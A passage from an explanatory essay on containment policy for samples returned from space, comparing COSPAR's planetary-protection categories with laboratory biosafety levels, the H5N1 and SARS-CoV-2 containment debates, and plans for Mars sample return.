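The timing in the heat question matters because a hot body could cool while it still had water, and life could then begin. The National Research Council chose 160 °C because the large molecules and membranes of known cells fall apart at about that temperature at ordinary pressure. No one had grown microbes above 113 °C. Growth above 160 °C might be possible under very high pressure, but the task group did not expect such pressures where missions would sample. It assumed that alien cells would depend on chemical bonds similar to those in ours.

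The answer to the radiation question depends on time and shielding. The task group estimated that organisms on the surface of a small body would take between 50,000 and 1 million years to die at the average background in space, 10 to 30 rads a year. Under a metre of loose soil, they might take 10 million years. Some *Deinococcus* bacteria, the most radiation-resistant microbes then known, can survive 2 million rads, which would take roughly 70,000 to 200,000 years to accumulate at that rate. Cosmic rays matter less deep inside an asteroid, but natural radioactivity has irradiated the rock there for more than 4 billion years. Pockets of ice could have protected dormant cells from much of this radiation.

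The task group sorted the bodies it considered into three groups:

| Recommendation in 1998 | Main bodies |
|---|---|
| No containment, high confidence | The Moon; Io; the outer 10 metres of comets on their first trip towards the Sun |
| No containment, lower confidence | Most types of asteroid; other comets; Callisto; Phobos and Deimos |
| Strict containment | Europa; Ganymede; P-type and D-type asteroids |

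P-type and D-type asteroids are very dark bodies found mostly in the outer asteroid belt and beyond. The task group had no sign of life on them and, for most of those observed, no evidence of past water. But scientists knew of no meteorites that matched them and could only speculate about their composition. The group therefore recommended the same containment for their samples as for samples from Europa, which probably has an ocean. It considered partial containment for doubtful cases and ruled it out.

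### Is one "yes" enough?

Uncertainty counts towards restriction under the test, for example when nobody knows whether a body ever had water. The original rule required a "no" to all six questions for restriction, and COSPAR's current wording also accepts "uncertain". The addition makes little difference if one reads the questions literally. The water question asks whether the "preponderance" of evidence shows that the body never had water, so if the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, the answer is already "no".

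One answer can also reasonably outweigh the others, because life as the task group understood it needs all of the following: water, energy, carbon, and protection from lethal heat and radiation. If any one of these is missing, life is excluded. Abundant organic matter is therefore no cause for concern if the body never had any water.

The test's weakness is that scientists may be wrong about the condition they think is missing. The task group wanted evidence "compelling enough to research scientists in the field", but it set no numerical standard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists answer "yes" when they are at least 90% sure. They are 90% sure that radiation has sterilised one asteroid, but only 50% sure of each of the other four reassuring statements, which concern water, energy, organic matter and heat. If the five judgements are independent, the chance that all five statements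 are false is 0.1 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 160. For another asteroid they are 80% sure of each statement, so the chance is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3,125. If no equivalent meteorites are known for either body, the test releases the sample from the first asteroid and restricts the one from the second, although the first is about 20 times as likely to have had conditions suitable for life.

Real judgements are not independent. Evidence of water, for instance, often comes with evidence about heat and organic matter. But the earlier example still shows why a panel should not stop at the first "yes", and the task group did not intend that. It said a "yes" to any question "argues against" containment, considered the answers together, and called its approach a guide rather than "an inflexible protocol". It also wanted an advisory committee to reconsider every body in the lower-confidence group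 when someone planned a mission there. COSPAR also asks for "the best multidisciplinary scientific advice", but its policy states the rule about the six answers without the task group's other cautions. How careful the test is in practice depends on how sure the advisers are before they say "yes".

A "yes" to the question about natural arrival means that Earth has received the same kind of material for billions of years without known harm, so a few more grams should not matter. Unlike the answers that clear a body on the other questions, it does not imply that the body is lifeless. One objection is that most meteorites spend a long time in space as small rocks, where radiation can sterilise them, while a spacecraft can deliver fresh material in a few years. The National Research Council replied that larger pieces, metres to tens of metres across, reach Earth quite often, and that they can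 shield their interiors from cosmic rays and deliver some of that material to the ground fairly gently.

Showing that the material is equivalent is harder. The task group thought fewer than ten parent bodies had supplied the vast majority of carbonaceous meteorites, which are dark and rich in carbon. An asteroid may look like those meteorites through a telescope but have a different history. A mission might therefore have to collect a sample before anyone could be sure the sample did not need containment.

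### A carbonaceous asteroid and an icy plume

Bennu and Ryugu are small carbonaceous asteroids, rich in carbon and in minerals altered by water. Ryugu is a C-type asteroid and Bennu is a closely related B-type, which the task group included with the C-types. Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, sprays water vapour and ice grains into space from beneath its surface. The task group did not assess Enceladus, so the answers for it below apply the 1998 questions to later findings.

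| Question | Bennu or Ryugu | Enceladus plume |
|---|---|---|
| Never any liquid water? | No. Water altered bodies of this type about 4.5 billion years ago. | No. There is an ocean under the ice today. |
| Never any usable energy? | Uncertain. A source probably existed for a time. | No. Water in contact with rock can supply chemical energy. |
| Never enough organic matter? | No. Such bodies contain plenty. | No. The Cassini spacecraft found organic compounds in the plume. |
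| Above 160 °C since the water disappeared? | Uncertain. Some such asteroids were, but many were not. | No. The water is still there. |
| Sterilising radiation? | Probably yes, except in any pockets of ice. | No. Ice shields the ocean, and the plume grains are fresh. |
| Natural arrival on Earth? | Probably yes, as carbonaceous meteorites. | No. Scientists know of no meteorites from Enceladus. |
| Result | Unrestricted | Restricted |

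For the asteroids, the result depends on the questions about radiation and natural arrival, and neither answer is completely firm. The radiation argument has an exception for ice, but Bennu and Ryugu orbit close enough to the Sun that ice is unlikely to last near the surface, where spacecraft collect their samples. The National Research Council used similar reasoning about the ground just below the surface of Phobos. The meteorite argument depends on whether the material that reaches Earth naturally is equivalent to the returned sample. Because the two arguments have different weaknesses, they make a stronger case together than either does alone. The task group rated the chance of a living organism in a C-type sample as extremely low but not necessarily zero.

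The task group thought that water, organic matter and an energy source had existed together, at least briefly, early in the history of some and possibly most C-type asteroids. It saw no reason to rule out that life began there. It still argued for release because any such life would have had to survive, dormant, for the 4 billion years since the water disappeared.

By contrast, any organisms in Enceladus's ocean could be alive now, and radiation on the way to Earth would not kill them. At the 30 rads a year used above, a 20-year journey would deliver 600 rads, a tiny fraction of what the hardiest bacteria survive. COSPAR's 2026 definitions list Enceladus with Mars and Europa as restricted-return bodies, although its table of targets leaves open whether return from icy moons in general is restricted or unrestricted.

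A plume mission might still be exempt from containment. In 1998 the task group exempted dust from any body if collecting it heated the grains to extreme temperatures. A spacecraft that flew through the plume fast enough might therefore sterilise the sample on impact. But the team would have to show that every grain had been hot enough, including those that landed elsewhere on the spacecraft. A team searching for life would also try to collect the grains gently to keep delicate molecules intact, which would weaken the case for an exemption.

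### How agencies classed the missions that have flown

Five missions have brought back material from beyond the Moon since COSPAR adopted the categories, and all five were classified as unrestricted returns. Their samples and the reasons for releasing them differ a good deal.

NASA's Genesis returned in 2004 with samples of solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. Individual atoms cannot carry organisms, so releasing the samples needed little biological argument. NASA's Stardust returned in 2006 with dust from the comet Wild 2. The 1998 framework supported releasing the dust because comet dust already falls on Earth and because Stardust caught the grains at about 6 kilometres per second, which heated many of them severely.

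Japan's Hayabusa returned grains from Itokawa, a stony asteroid, in 2010. Stony asteroids are mostly dry, and many were strongly heated early in their history. They are the likely source of ordinary chondrites, the most common meteorites on Earth. The task group considered life on them practically impossible, but had a small reservation about fragments that other asteroids might have left on the surface. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned material from Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned material from Bennu in 2023. The case for those two relied on the arguments about carbonaceous asteroids.

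China's Tianwen-2, launched in 2025, is to bring back a sample from Kamoʻoalewa, a small asteroid that stays close to Earth as both orbit the Sun. Telescope observations suggest that the asteroid is stony and possibly a fragment of the Moon. Whether or not it came from the Moon, the answers to the six questions would point to unrestricted return. But if the spacecraft found something more like a D-type asteroid, those answers could change after launch, which is the situation the abandonment rule is meant to cover.

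No mission has yet completed a restricted return under the post-1984 scheme, and nobody has brought back samples from Mars, Europa or Enceladus. There is no record of a team keeping the chain of contact broken from another world to a laboratory, or of a panel deciding that an unsterilised sample was safe to release. No agency has had to abandon a sample under the rule.

The unrestricted missions provide only indirect evidence about restricted return. Genesis's parachutes failed to open, and its capsule broke apart when it hit the Utah desert. Scientists still recovered much of the solar wind, and the crash posed no biological risk. With a restricted sample on board, it would have been the destructive impact that COSPAR prohibits. One crash in five returns does not give a failure rate for restricted missions, whose engineers would have to design for this hazard from the start, but it shows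 that a competent team can lose a capsule during landing. In 2020, stones wedged open the lid of OSIRIS-REx's sampling head, and material drifted into space. The team stowed the head early and saved most of the sample. On a restricted mission, it would also have had to account for any particles that had settled on the outside of the spacecraft.

The lack of harm from these five missions does not show that the six-question test works. The advisers expected the samples to be lifeless, and releasing samples at random from the same asteroids and comets would have produced the same record. Engineers can test seals, capsules and sterilisation methods separately, and laboratories have decades of experience in containing dangerous microbes from Earth. But the most thoroughly documented attempt at the whole sequence with real samples is still Apollo, when NASA opened the capsule at sea.

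## Biosafety levels, 1974 to 2026: tiers for known microbes

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes from Earth use a four-tier system. Much like COSPAR, its first designers had to decide how much protection to require against organisms that nobody had yet seen do any harm.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another, and some worried that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might be dangerous. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause in certain experiments. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up an advisory committee on the subject. Researchers at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could continue if containment matched the estimated risk.

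NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, with four levels of physical containment called P1 to P4. Since nobody had measured the hazard, NIH ranked many experiments by where the DNA came from. Primate DNA required stricter containment than DNA from fish or frogs because it seemed more likely to carry something that could infect people.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a ranking of known disease agents in 1974. In 1984, the year COSPAR adopted its categories, CDC and NIH issued the first edition of a joint manual for work with microbes in general. Its four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, replaced the earlier levels P1 to P4. LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* notes that people still speak of a "P3 laboratory".

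The manual has no legal force of its own. The current edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes itself in its foreword as advisory but acknowledges that some people use it as a regulation. Like COSPAR's policy, the manual becomes binding when a government or funder writes it into its own rules.

### What each level adds

Each level keeps the measures of the one below and adds to them. The most important piece of equipment is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters what it blows out. In outline, these are the levels that CDC and NIH describe in the fifth edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009):

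| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-known ones that rarely make healthy adults ill | Hand washing, no food, decontamination of waste | Open bench, coat and gloves | Ordinary laboratory with a door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella* | Training with pathogens, restricted access during work | Biosafety cabinet for anything that may splash or form a mist | Self-closing doors, an eyewash |
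| BSL-3 | Those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Stricter control of access, medical monitoring of staff | Cabinet for all open work, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Life-threatening ones with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on leaving | Gas-tight cabinet with built-in gloves, or a full-body suit with its own air | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered exhaust, treatment of liquid waste |

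Air flows inward at the upper two levels, whereas a leak in Apollo's nitrogen cabinets would have blown outwards. Inward airflow protects people but does not keep a sample clean, which complicates using BSL-4 as a model for handling Martian samples.

### Why a dangerous microbe does not fix the level

A *risk group* classifies a microbe by the danger it poses, while a biosafety level also depends on what someone intends to do with the microbe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft of a new biosafety policy, calls the two "related but not equivalent". People easily confuse their numbers because there are four of each.

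Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls its tiers "hazard groups" and defines them in *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026). Group 1 microbes are unlikely to cause human disease. Group 2 microbes can cause disease but are unlikely to spread in the community, and effective prevention or treatment usually exists. Group 3 microbes can cause severe disease and may spread, but effective prevention or treatment usually exists. Group 4 microbes cause severe disease and are likely to spread, and there is usually no effective prevention or treatment.

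A microbe's group can therefore change even if the microbe itself has not. In 2023 HSE moved three viruses, including the one that causes Kyasanur Forest disease, into Group 3 after updated advice on vaccines. The groups are also based on the risk to a healthy adult, so a laboratory has to consider separately whether any staff are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

Different kinds of work with the same microbe can require different containment levels, even though its risk group stays the same. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Advisory* puts the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in Risk Group 3, because the illness is severe but spreads only to a limited extent between people. Staff who grow the virus or infect animals with it must work at Containment Level 3, Canada's counterpart of BSL-3. Staff who test a patient's sample without growing the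 virus may work at Level 2 with some additional precautions.

The reason is that a culture can hold far more live virus than a swab, and its handlers shake, spin and pipette it. In its guidance on MERS, the UK Government supports the distinction by reporting that laboratory infections with the related SARS virus had occurred only in laboratories that were growing it.

Laboratories can also combine the facilities of one level with the practices of another. For hantaviruses, which people usually catch from rodents, CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 for blood serum from patients. Their *Agent Summary Statements* advise handling possibly infected tissue in a BSL-2 room using BSL-3 practices.

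Countries differ in how strictly they tie containment levels to a microbe's hazard group. British law sets a containment level for each group, so a Group 2 microbe goes to Containment Level 2. HSE marks certain Group 3 microbes that do not normally infect through the air, and laboratories handling them may drop some of the Level 3 building requirements but must still train and supervise staff to the Level 3 standard. In the United States, NIH treats the group as a starting point, and a risk assessment can move the level up or down.

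### Assigning a level to an unknown microbe

An unstudied microbe is this system's closest equivalent to an extraterrestrial sample. Both NIH and HSE warn that a microbe missing from their lists is not necessarily in Group 1. In Britain, whoever plans the work must choose a provisional group from the available evidence and, if unsure between two, use the higher. Any unclassified virus isolated from a human is treated as at least Group 2 until evidence shows that it is unlikely to cause disease.

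Most of that evidence comes from related microbes. Florida State University's *BSL-4* guidance extends that level to microbes that the immune system recognises in much the same way as BSL-4 agents. Staff may move the work to a lower level once they have sufficient data. During the SARS outbreak, the US *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens Associated with SARS-CoV* applied similar caution to unidentified viruses. Laboratories that recovered a virus from a SARS patient's specimen had to first characterise it at BSL-3.

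For organisms assembled from several sources, NIH proposes starting with the highest risk group among the sources. Researchers would assume that every genetic sequence works as it did in its original host, then ask what the sequences might do in combination. If a new or emerging microbe has no risk group and no recommended level in the US manual, the local committee would have to ask NIH for one and could not approve the work until NIH answered.

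These rules would give little guidance on a Martian organism. It might have no known relatives, and there would be no patients to learn from. Of HSE's criteria, only the one about treatment could be answered readily, because no treatment would exist. The instruction to choose the higher group would then push the organism towards Group 4 simply because so little was known about it.

The groups also cover fewer kinds of harm than backward contamination could cause. HSE's advisory committee considers only human health when it assigns a group, and separate British orders cover animal pathogens. NIH's draft leaves out plant pathogens that do not make people ill. An organism that could devastate crops or ocean plankton could therefore be placed in Group 1 if it is harmless to people.

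### The argument over H5N1

In 2012 two teams published experiments with H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in people but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each produced versions that could spread among ferrets through the air. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The teams worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions, and critics said the work belonged at BSL-4, according to the ethics review *Gain-of-Function Research*.

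NIH put the question to its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which it had set up in 1974. CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* (2013) describes the meeting on 24 January 2013. Dawn Wooley, a biologist on the committee, argued that Group 4 is defined by serious disease that nobody can prevent or treat and a high risk to the community, and she could not see how the community risk in this case was low. She said that if the committee accepted BSL-3, it would be telling taxpayers that the work went on "in less than the safest conditions".

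The other side relied partly on antiviral drugs, which still worked against H5N1, and on a US government stockpile of more than 40 million vaccine doses. The committee's working group acknowledged how much depended on these, and said that a drug-resistant strain would need higher containment. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist, doubted that vaccines would help as much as the others hoped, because many people might refuse them after an accident.

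Capacity was the other consideration. Joseph Kanabrocki of the University of Chicago said that a BSL-4 rule would halt influenza research because such laboratories are few and very expensive to run. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, against 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States alone in 2008. The shortage would make a strict rule more disruptive, but it does not affect how dangerous the virus is. Daniel Perez, a flu researcher, argued on safety grounds that BSL-3 with the extra measures was no less safe, and that crowding the work into a few BSL-4 laboratories might overload them.

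The committee endorsed a strengthened BSL-3 that, among other additions, barred working alone and required anyone exposed to isolate outside the home. Wooley cast the only vote against, and Zoloth called her own vote "a guarded, grumpy yes". In February 2013 NIH added further measures to its guidelines, effective immediately. Its 2026 draft would keep this research at the same strengthened BSL-3.

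### The argument over coronaviruses

Authorities disagreed mainly about when to relax containment for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. CDC's interim guidelines of May 2020 set BSL-3. According to NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*, the agency then told local committees to start their assessments by treating the virus as Risk Group 3. The European Commission also chose Group 3. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority explains that the Commission added a footnote so that large-scale testing could continue. In HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021), Britain also placed the virus in Group 3 and allowed some work at Level 2.

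By late 2024 most people had some immunity, and vaccines and drugs were available. On 20 December NIH moved the virus to Group 2, and CDC now recommends BSL-2 as a minimum, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Britain's HSE made the same change 15 months later, on 24 March 2026.

American universities also interpret the new guidance differently. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) and UCLA's rules both require "BSL-2+", meaning BSL-2 with added precautions, for work with the virus outside living animals. For infected animals, Mount Sinai requires the animal version of BSL-3, while UCLA allows the animal version of BSL-2 with respiratory protection.

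A more lasting disagreement is over how to classify coronaviruses that nobody has discovered yet. Current NIH guidelines list the SARS and MERS viruses in Group 3 and all other coronaviruses in Group 2. HSE has listed novel coronaviruses in Group 3 since 2023. The main evidence about an unknown microbe is its known relatives. Several human coronaviruses cause ordinary colds, which supports the American default, but three have caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, which supports the British one.

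### Why the World Health Organization dropped fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 2020. Earlier editions had sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, and many readers concluded that a Group 3 microbe always needs a level 3 laboratory. This assumption can waste money on low-risk work and give false comfort, since a laboratory of the right level does not make up for poorly trained staff.

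Under the new manual, a laboratory first assesses how likely an accident is and how bad the result would be, based on the microbe, the procedure, the quantity and the skill of the people. All laboratories meet *core requirements*, which cover good technique, training, waste and protective clothing. If these do not reduce the risk enough, the laboratory adds *heightened control measures* chosen for the hazard. *Maximum containment measures* are for the most dangerous work and resemble BSL-4.

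WHO gives COVID-19 testing as its example. Rapid tests took place outside laboratories, while people isolating live virus worked under heightened controls. A rule based on the virus alone would have required the same kind of facility for both. WHO also argues that flexibility lets laboratories with small budgets spend money where it reduces risk the most.

The drawback of case-by-case assessment is that two competent committees can assess the same work and disagree, as those at Mount Sinai and UCLA did. A fixed level also gives inspectors something to check, and British law depends on that. The American manual combines the two approaches. It keeps the four levels, but its editors say its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means judging each planned procedure.

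### US policy in 2026

Two federal efforts are changing the rules in the United States. The first began in May 2025, when Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might make microbes more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules in July 2026, forbidding federal agencies to fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research at any biosafety level. Work falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also have significant negative consequences for society.

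Research that only might produce one of those outcomes can go ahead after review by a new independent body. Researchers must attest in writing which class their proposal falls into, and they or their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for a violation. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that take federal money must report it.

The policy replaces rules based on lists of microbes with a judgement about consequences, a change in the same direction as WHO's, and it has drawn a similar complaint. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation think the wording is too vague to determine which studies qualify. Other specialists told Infection Control Today, in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), that the limits could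 leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Agencies had until about 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, counting from the policy's date of 20 July. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued that guidance and the review body exists (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The second effort is NIH's own "Biosafety Modernization Initiative", launched in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). On 19 August 2026, NIH released a draft policy to replace its existing guidelines, which descend from those of 1976 and cover only engineered genetic material. The draft would cover any laboratory research with a biohazard that could affect human health, at every institution that receives NIH funding. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version yet.

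The draft would relax oversight of low-risk work but keep it strict for higher-risk work. At present, a local committee needs NIH's approval to lower the containment for any project (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, it could decide alone for Group 2 microbes, but the first request of its kind for a Group 3 or Group 4 microbe would still go to NIH. NIH also asked commenters whether risk groups are still a useful baseline or whether biosafety levels should replace them in that role, though WHO had already moved away from both.

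### Do the levels prevent infections?

Researchers have reported laboratory infections since 1897. Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin surveyed American and foreign laboratories for decades and counted 4,079 cases and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They knew the count was too low, because many laboratories chose not to report cases or never looked for infections without symptoms.

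For 2000 to 2021, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 infections and escapes involving 51 pathogens. That is about 14 a year, compared with 83 a year in the earlier surveys. Biosafety levels do not explain the whole difference, because the two counts include different kinds of events and were collected differently. There is also now a vaccine for hepatitis B, which was one of the ten most common laboratory infections in the older surveys.

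Between 2004 and 2010, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases of closely regulated microbes and toxins. Eleven reports involved an infected worker, and none of these workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these materials in 2010. If that number had been the same every year, the rate would have been roughly 1.5 reported infections per 10,000 workers a year. This rate is low, but it includes only infections that someone noticed, in a group under unusual scrutiny.

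High containment has also failed. Laboratory workers caught SARS in Singapore and Taiwan in the months after the 2003 epidemic, and in China in early 2004. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six escapes: one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. In the 2000 to 2021 study, errors in procedure accounted for 69.3% of incidents. Filters and airlocks cannot prevent all of these errors, which supports WHO's emphasis on competence. Such percentages are uncertain, however, because in many cases the cause of infection is never established, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*.

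Three-quarters of the escapes in the same study involved Risk Group 3 microbes, and 6.6% involved Group 4. This could mean that BSL-3 laboratories are less safe than BSL-4 ones, but there are also far more of them, and nobody knows how many exist worldwide. A fair comparison would need infections per hour of similar work at each level. Even then, the most hazardous procedures go to the strictest laboratories, so a well-run BSL-4 laboratory might have more accidents than a careless BSL-2 one.

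The case for the levels therefore rests mainly on engineering and on knowledge of how infections spread. Engineers can measure whether a cabinet captures a mist or a room draws air inwards, and both should reduce exposure. Nobody knows how much each additional level reduces infections. NIH's draft would help by requiring institutions to publish their incident reports and by creating a national centre to analyse accidents and near misses. But the centre could calculate accident rates only if laboratories also recorded how much work they do at each level.

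## Mars samples, 1997 to 2026: what the strictest tier demands

COSPAR restricts samples from Mars by name, without applying the six-question test. This separate treatment dates from 1997, when the US National Research Council published a report on Mars, a year before it wrote the questions for other bodies.

If the test did apply, Mars might pass with a single "yes" to the last question, about material reaching Earth naturally. Collectors have found several hundred meteorites from Mars, and gas trapped in some matches the Martian air that the Viking landers measured.

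### The argument from meteorites

Asteroid and comet impacts knock rock off Mars, and some of it eventually falls to Earth. Benjamin Weiss and colleagues found in 2000 that the inside of one Martian meteorite, ALH84001, had stayed below about 40 °C since before it left the planet. Robert Zubrin, an American aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, has long argued that these natural arrivals make the danger from returned samples negligible. If Mars has microbes, he reasons, they have been landing here for billions of years, and a few hundred grams more in a capsule will make no difference. He adds that germs evolve alongside their hosts, so Martian ones would be poor at infecting anything on Earth, and that organisms from a frozen desert would be outcompeted by local ones.

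Fairén and colleagues (2018), in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, wanted looser rules for outbound missions and agreed that any Martian microbes have been reaching Earth for billions of years. They still wanted to keep the rules on returning samples, because nobody knows whether the samples could endanger people or the biosphere.

In 1997 the National Research Council judged that a Martian organism was unlikely to do significant harm but that the risk was not zero, and it recommended containing samples until tests showed they were harmless. A new committee replaced those conclusions in 2009 with the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*, which considered whether an escaped organism could cause widespread disease, damage ecosystems or do harm through toxins. By then, according to SpacePolicyOnline's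 *NRC Updates Planetary Protection Guidelines for Mars Sample Return*, discoveries had made it more plausible that Mars once had widespread habitable environments and might still have some.

The 2009 committee replied that nobody can tell whether meteorites have ever carried living Martian organisms to Earth. It knew of no harm from them in modern times but could not rule out harm in the distant past.

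The weakest point in Zubrin's argument is the time that meteorites spend in space. Most known Martian meteorites drifted for roughly a million to 20 million years as fairly small rocks. Even a million years of background radiation is at least five times the dose that the hardiest known bacteria survive, whereas a spacecraft could bring a sample home in about a year.

David Warmflash and Benjamin Weiss reported in *Did Life Come from Another World?* (2005) that about a tonne of Martian rock lands on Earth each year, but only one piece in ten million arrives within a year of leaving Mars. If the pieces are of similar size, these fast arrivals average a tenth of a gram a year. China's Tianwen-3 mission aims to return at least 500 grams, which would take 5,000 years to arrive naturally at that rate. Over 10 million years, though, the same rate delivers a tonne, and life on Earth has survived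 that.

That record is good evidence against a Martian organism that would readily survive the trip and also cause a global catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against lesser harm. If a Martian microbe wiped out a few species a million years ago, nobody would connect the loss with a meteorite. Microbiologists have studied disease for about 150 years, and on average only 15 grams of fast-arriving Martian meteorites would land in that time.

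The meteorites are also a biased selection. Almost all of them are hard igneous rocks, probably because weaker rocks break up when an impact throws them off the planet. NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been collecting samples since 2021, has also taken sedimentary rock, which is more likely to preserve traces of life. Scientists know of hardly any Martian sedimentary rock that has reached Earth naturally. Even if COSPAR applied the sixth question to Mars, a panel could reasonably answer "uncertain" for these samples.

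Zubrin's point about hosts works best for viruses, which depend on the machinery of the cells they infect. Other microbes can harm species they did not evolve to infect. *Legionella* bacteria, for example, infect amoebae in fresh water but can cause fatal pneumonia in people who inhale them. A microbe could also crowd out a native species without infecting anything.

The meteorites support the National Research Council's low estimate of the risk, but they do not show that any organisms in a fresh, shielded sample would be harmless. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much to spend on preventing harm that is very unlikely but could be irreversible.

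### Getting the sample home

In slides for a December 2024 meeting of its Panel, COSPAR (2024) explained what restricted return requires of a Mars mission. The team has to close the sample canister, verify the seal, and keep it closed until staff can open it inside a containment facility. COSPAR also called for formal approval at three points: before launch, before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and before it commits to entering Earth's atmosphere. The last approval matters most because nobody can steer the capsule away after that point. The 2026 policy does not list these reviews, although an agency could still hold them.

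NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) designed their joint campaign around these requirements. A small rocket would launch the sample tubes from Mars in a single container. A European orbiter would catch the container and seal it inside more layers, keeping its dusty surface away from anything that would touch Earth.

Conditions in low Mars orbit might help by inactivating microbes on stray dust. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) reports that microbes on the outside of a spacecraft, and on dust particles there, can become inactive within a few Martian days. The result applies to Earth microbes on exposed surfaces, so engineers would still have to deal with dust in crevices and assume that Martian organisms are no tougher.

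The designers gave the entry capsule no parachute, so it could not fail the way Genesis did. It would hit the ground at its full falling speed, and energy-absorbing material around the container would cushion the impact.

### A laboratory that is both sealed and clean

The 2009 committee wanted agencies to presume that Mars samples are hazardous and quarantine them in the kind of laboratory that handles Ebola, SpaceNews reported. It also wanted the laboratory's design and construction to begin earlier than experts had previously advised.

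An ordinary BSL-4 laboratory would contain the sample but could contaminate it. The inward airflow carries dust and microbes, staff use strong disinfectants, and gloves, seals and suits give off organic vapours. In *Mars sample return campaign*, McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026) expect the rock to contain less than 10 to 40 parts per million of organic carbon. A 10-gram core would hold at most 0.4 milligrams, so even slight contamination could hide what scientists are looking for. Contamination could also be mistaken for Martian life, which would keep a harmless sample in containment.

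A cleanroom protects its contents by blowing filtered air outwards, which is the wrong direction for containment. European engineers have developed one solution, the double-walled isolator. The sample sits in an inner chamber full of clean gas, and pumps keep the gap between the two walls at a lower pressure than both the chamber and the room outside. If either wall leaks, clean gas from the chamber or air from the room flows into the gap, so the sample stays clean and nothing escapes into the room. Filters clean the gas that the pumps draw off.

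Samples are awkward to handle in the isolator because staff have to work through its two walls or use robots. Every instrument has to fit inside the isolator or connect to it without breaking the seal, so scientists have to decide early which instruments the safety tests need and which can wait until the sample is released.

### How small a particle to contain

How good the seals and filters must be depends on the size of the smallest thing that might be dangerous. Planners had generally worked with a limit of 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), about the size of the smallest known free-living cells. The European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, reviewed that limit for ESA in *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* (2012) and found it too large.

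Its main reason was that much smaller particles can carry genes. Some viruses are well below 0.2 micrometres across, and so are gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles of about 0.03 micrometres that carry DNA between certain bacteria. The Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more be below one in a million. If engineers could not achieve that, it would consider tolerating the release of a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, subject to review, but nothing larger.

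Proving that a building meets this standard is very difficult. A grain of dust 10 micrometres across has the volume of a billion particles of 0.01 micrometres. Standard high-efficiency filters stop at least 99.97% of particles of 0.3 micrometres. They stop a larger share of much smaller particles, whose random motion carries them into the fibres. At the rated efficiency, two filters in series would let through about 90 of every billion particles. Engineers therefore also have to keep nearly all of the dust from reaching the filters.

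The case for such a small limit also depends on life on Mars and Earth using much the same genetic system, because otherwise a Martian virus or gene transfer agent probably couldn't affect Earth organisms. That similarity would be a remarkable coincidence unless life on the two planets had a common ancestor. But the exchange of meteorites makes common ancestry possible, so Zubrin's premise gives some support to a stricter rule.

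### How scientists would clear a sample

Earlier plans relied partly on exposing living things to Martian material. NASA's 2002 draft protocol, for example, included tests on cells, animals and plants. A COSPAR working group led by Gerhard Kminek of ESA later concluded that nobody can reliably predict how an organism, even one from Earth, will behave in a new environment.

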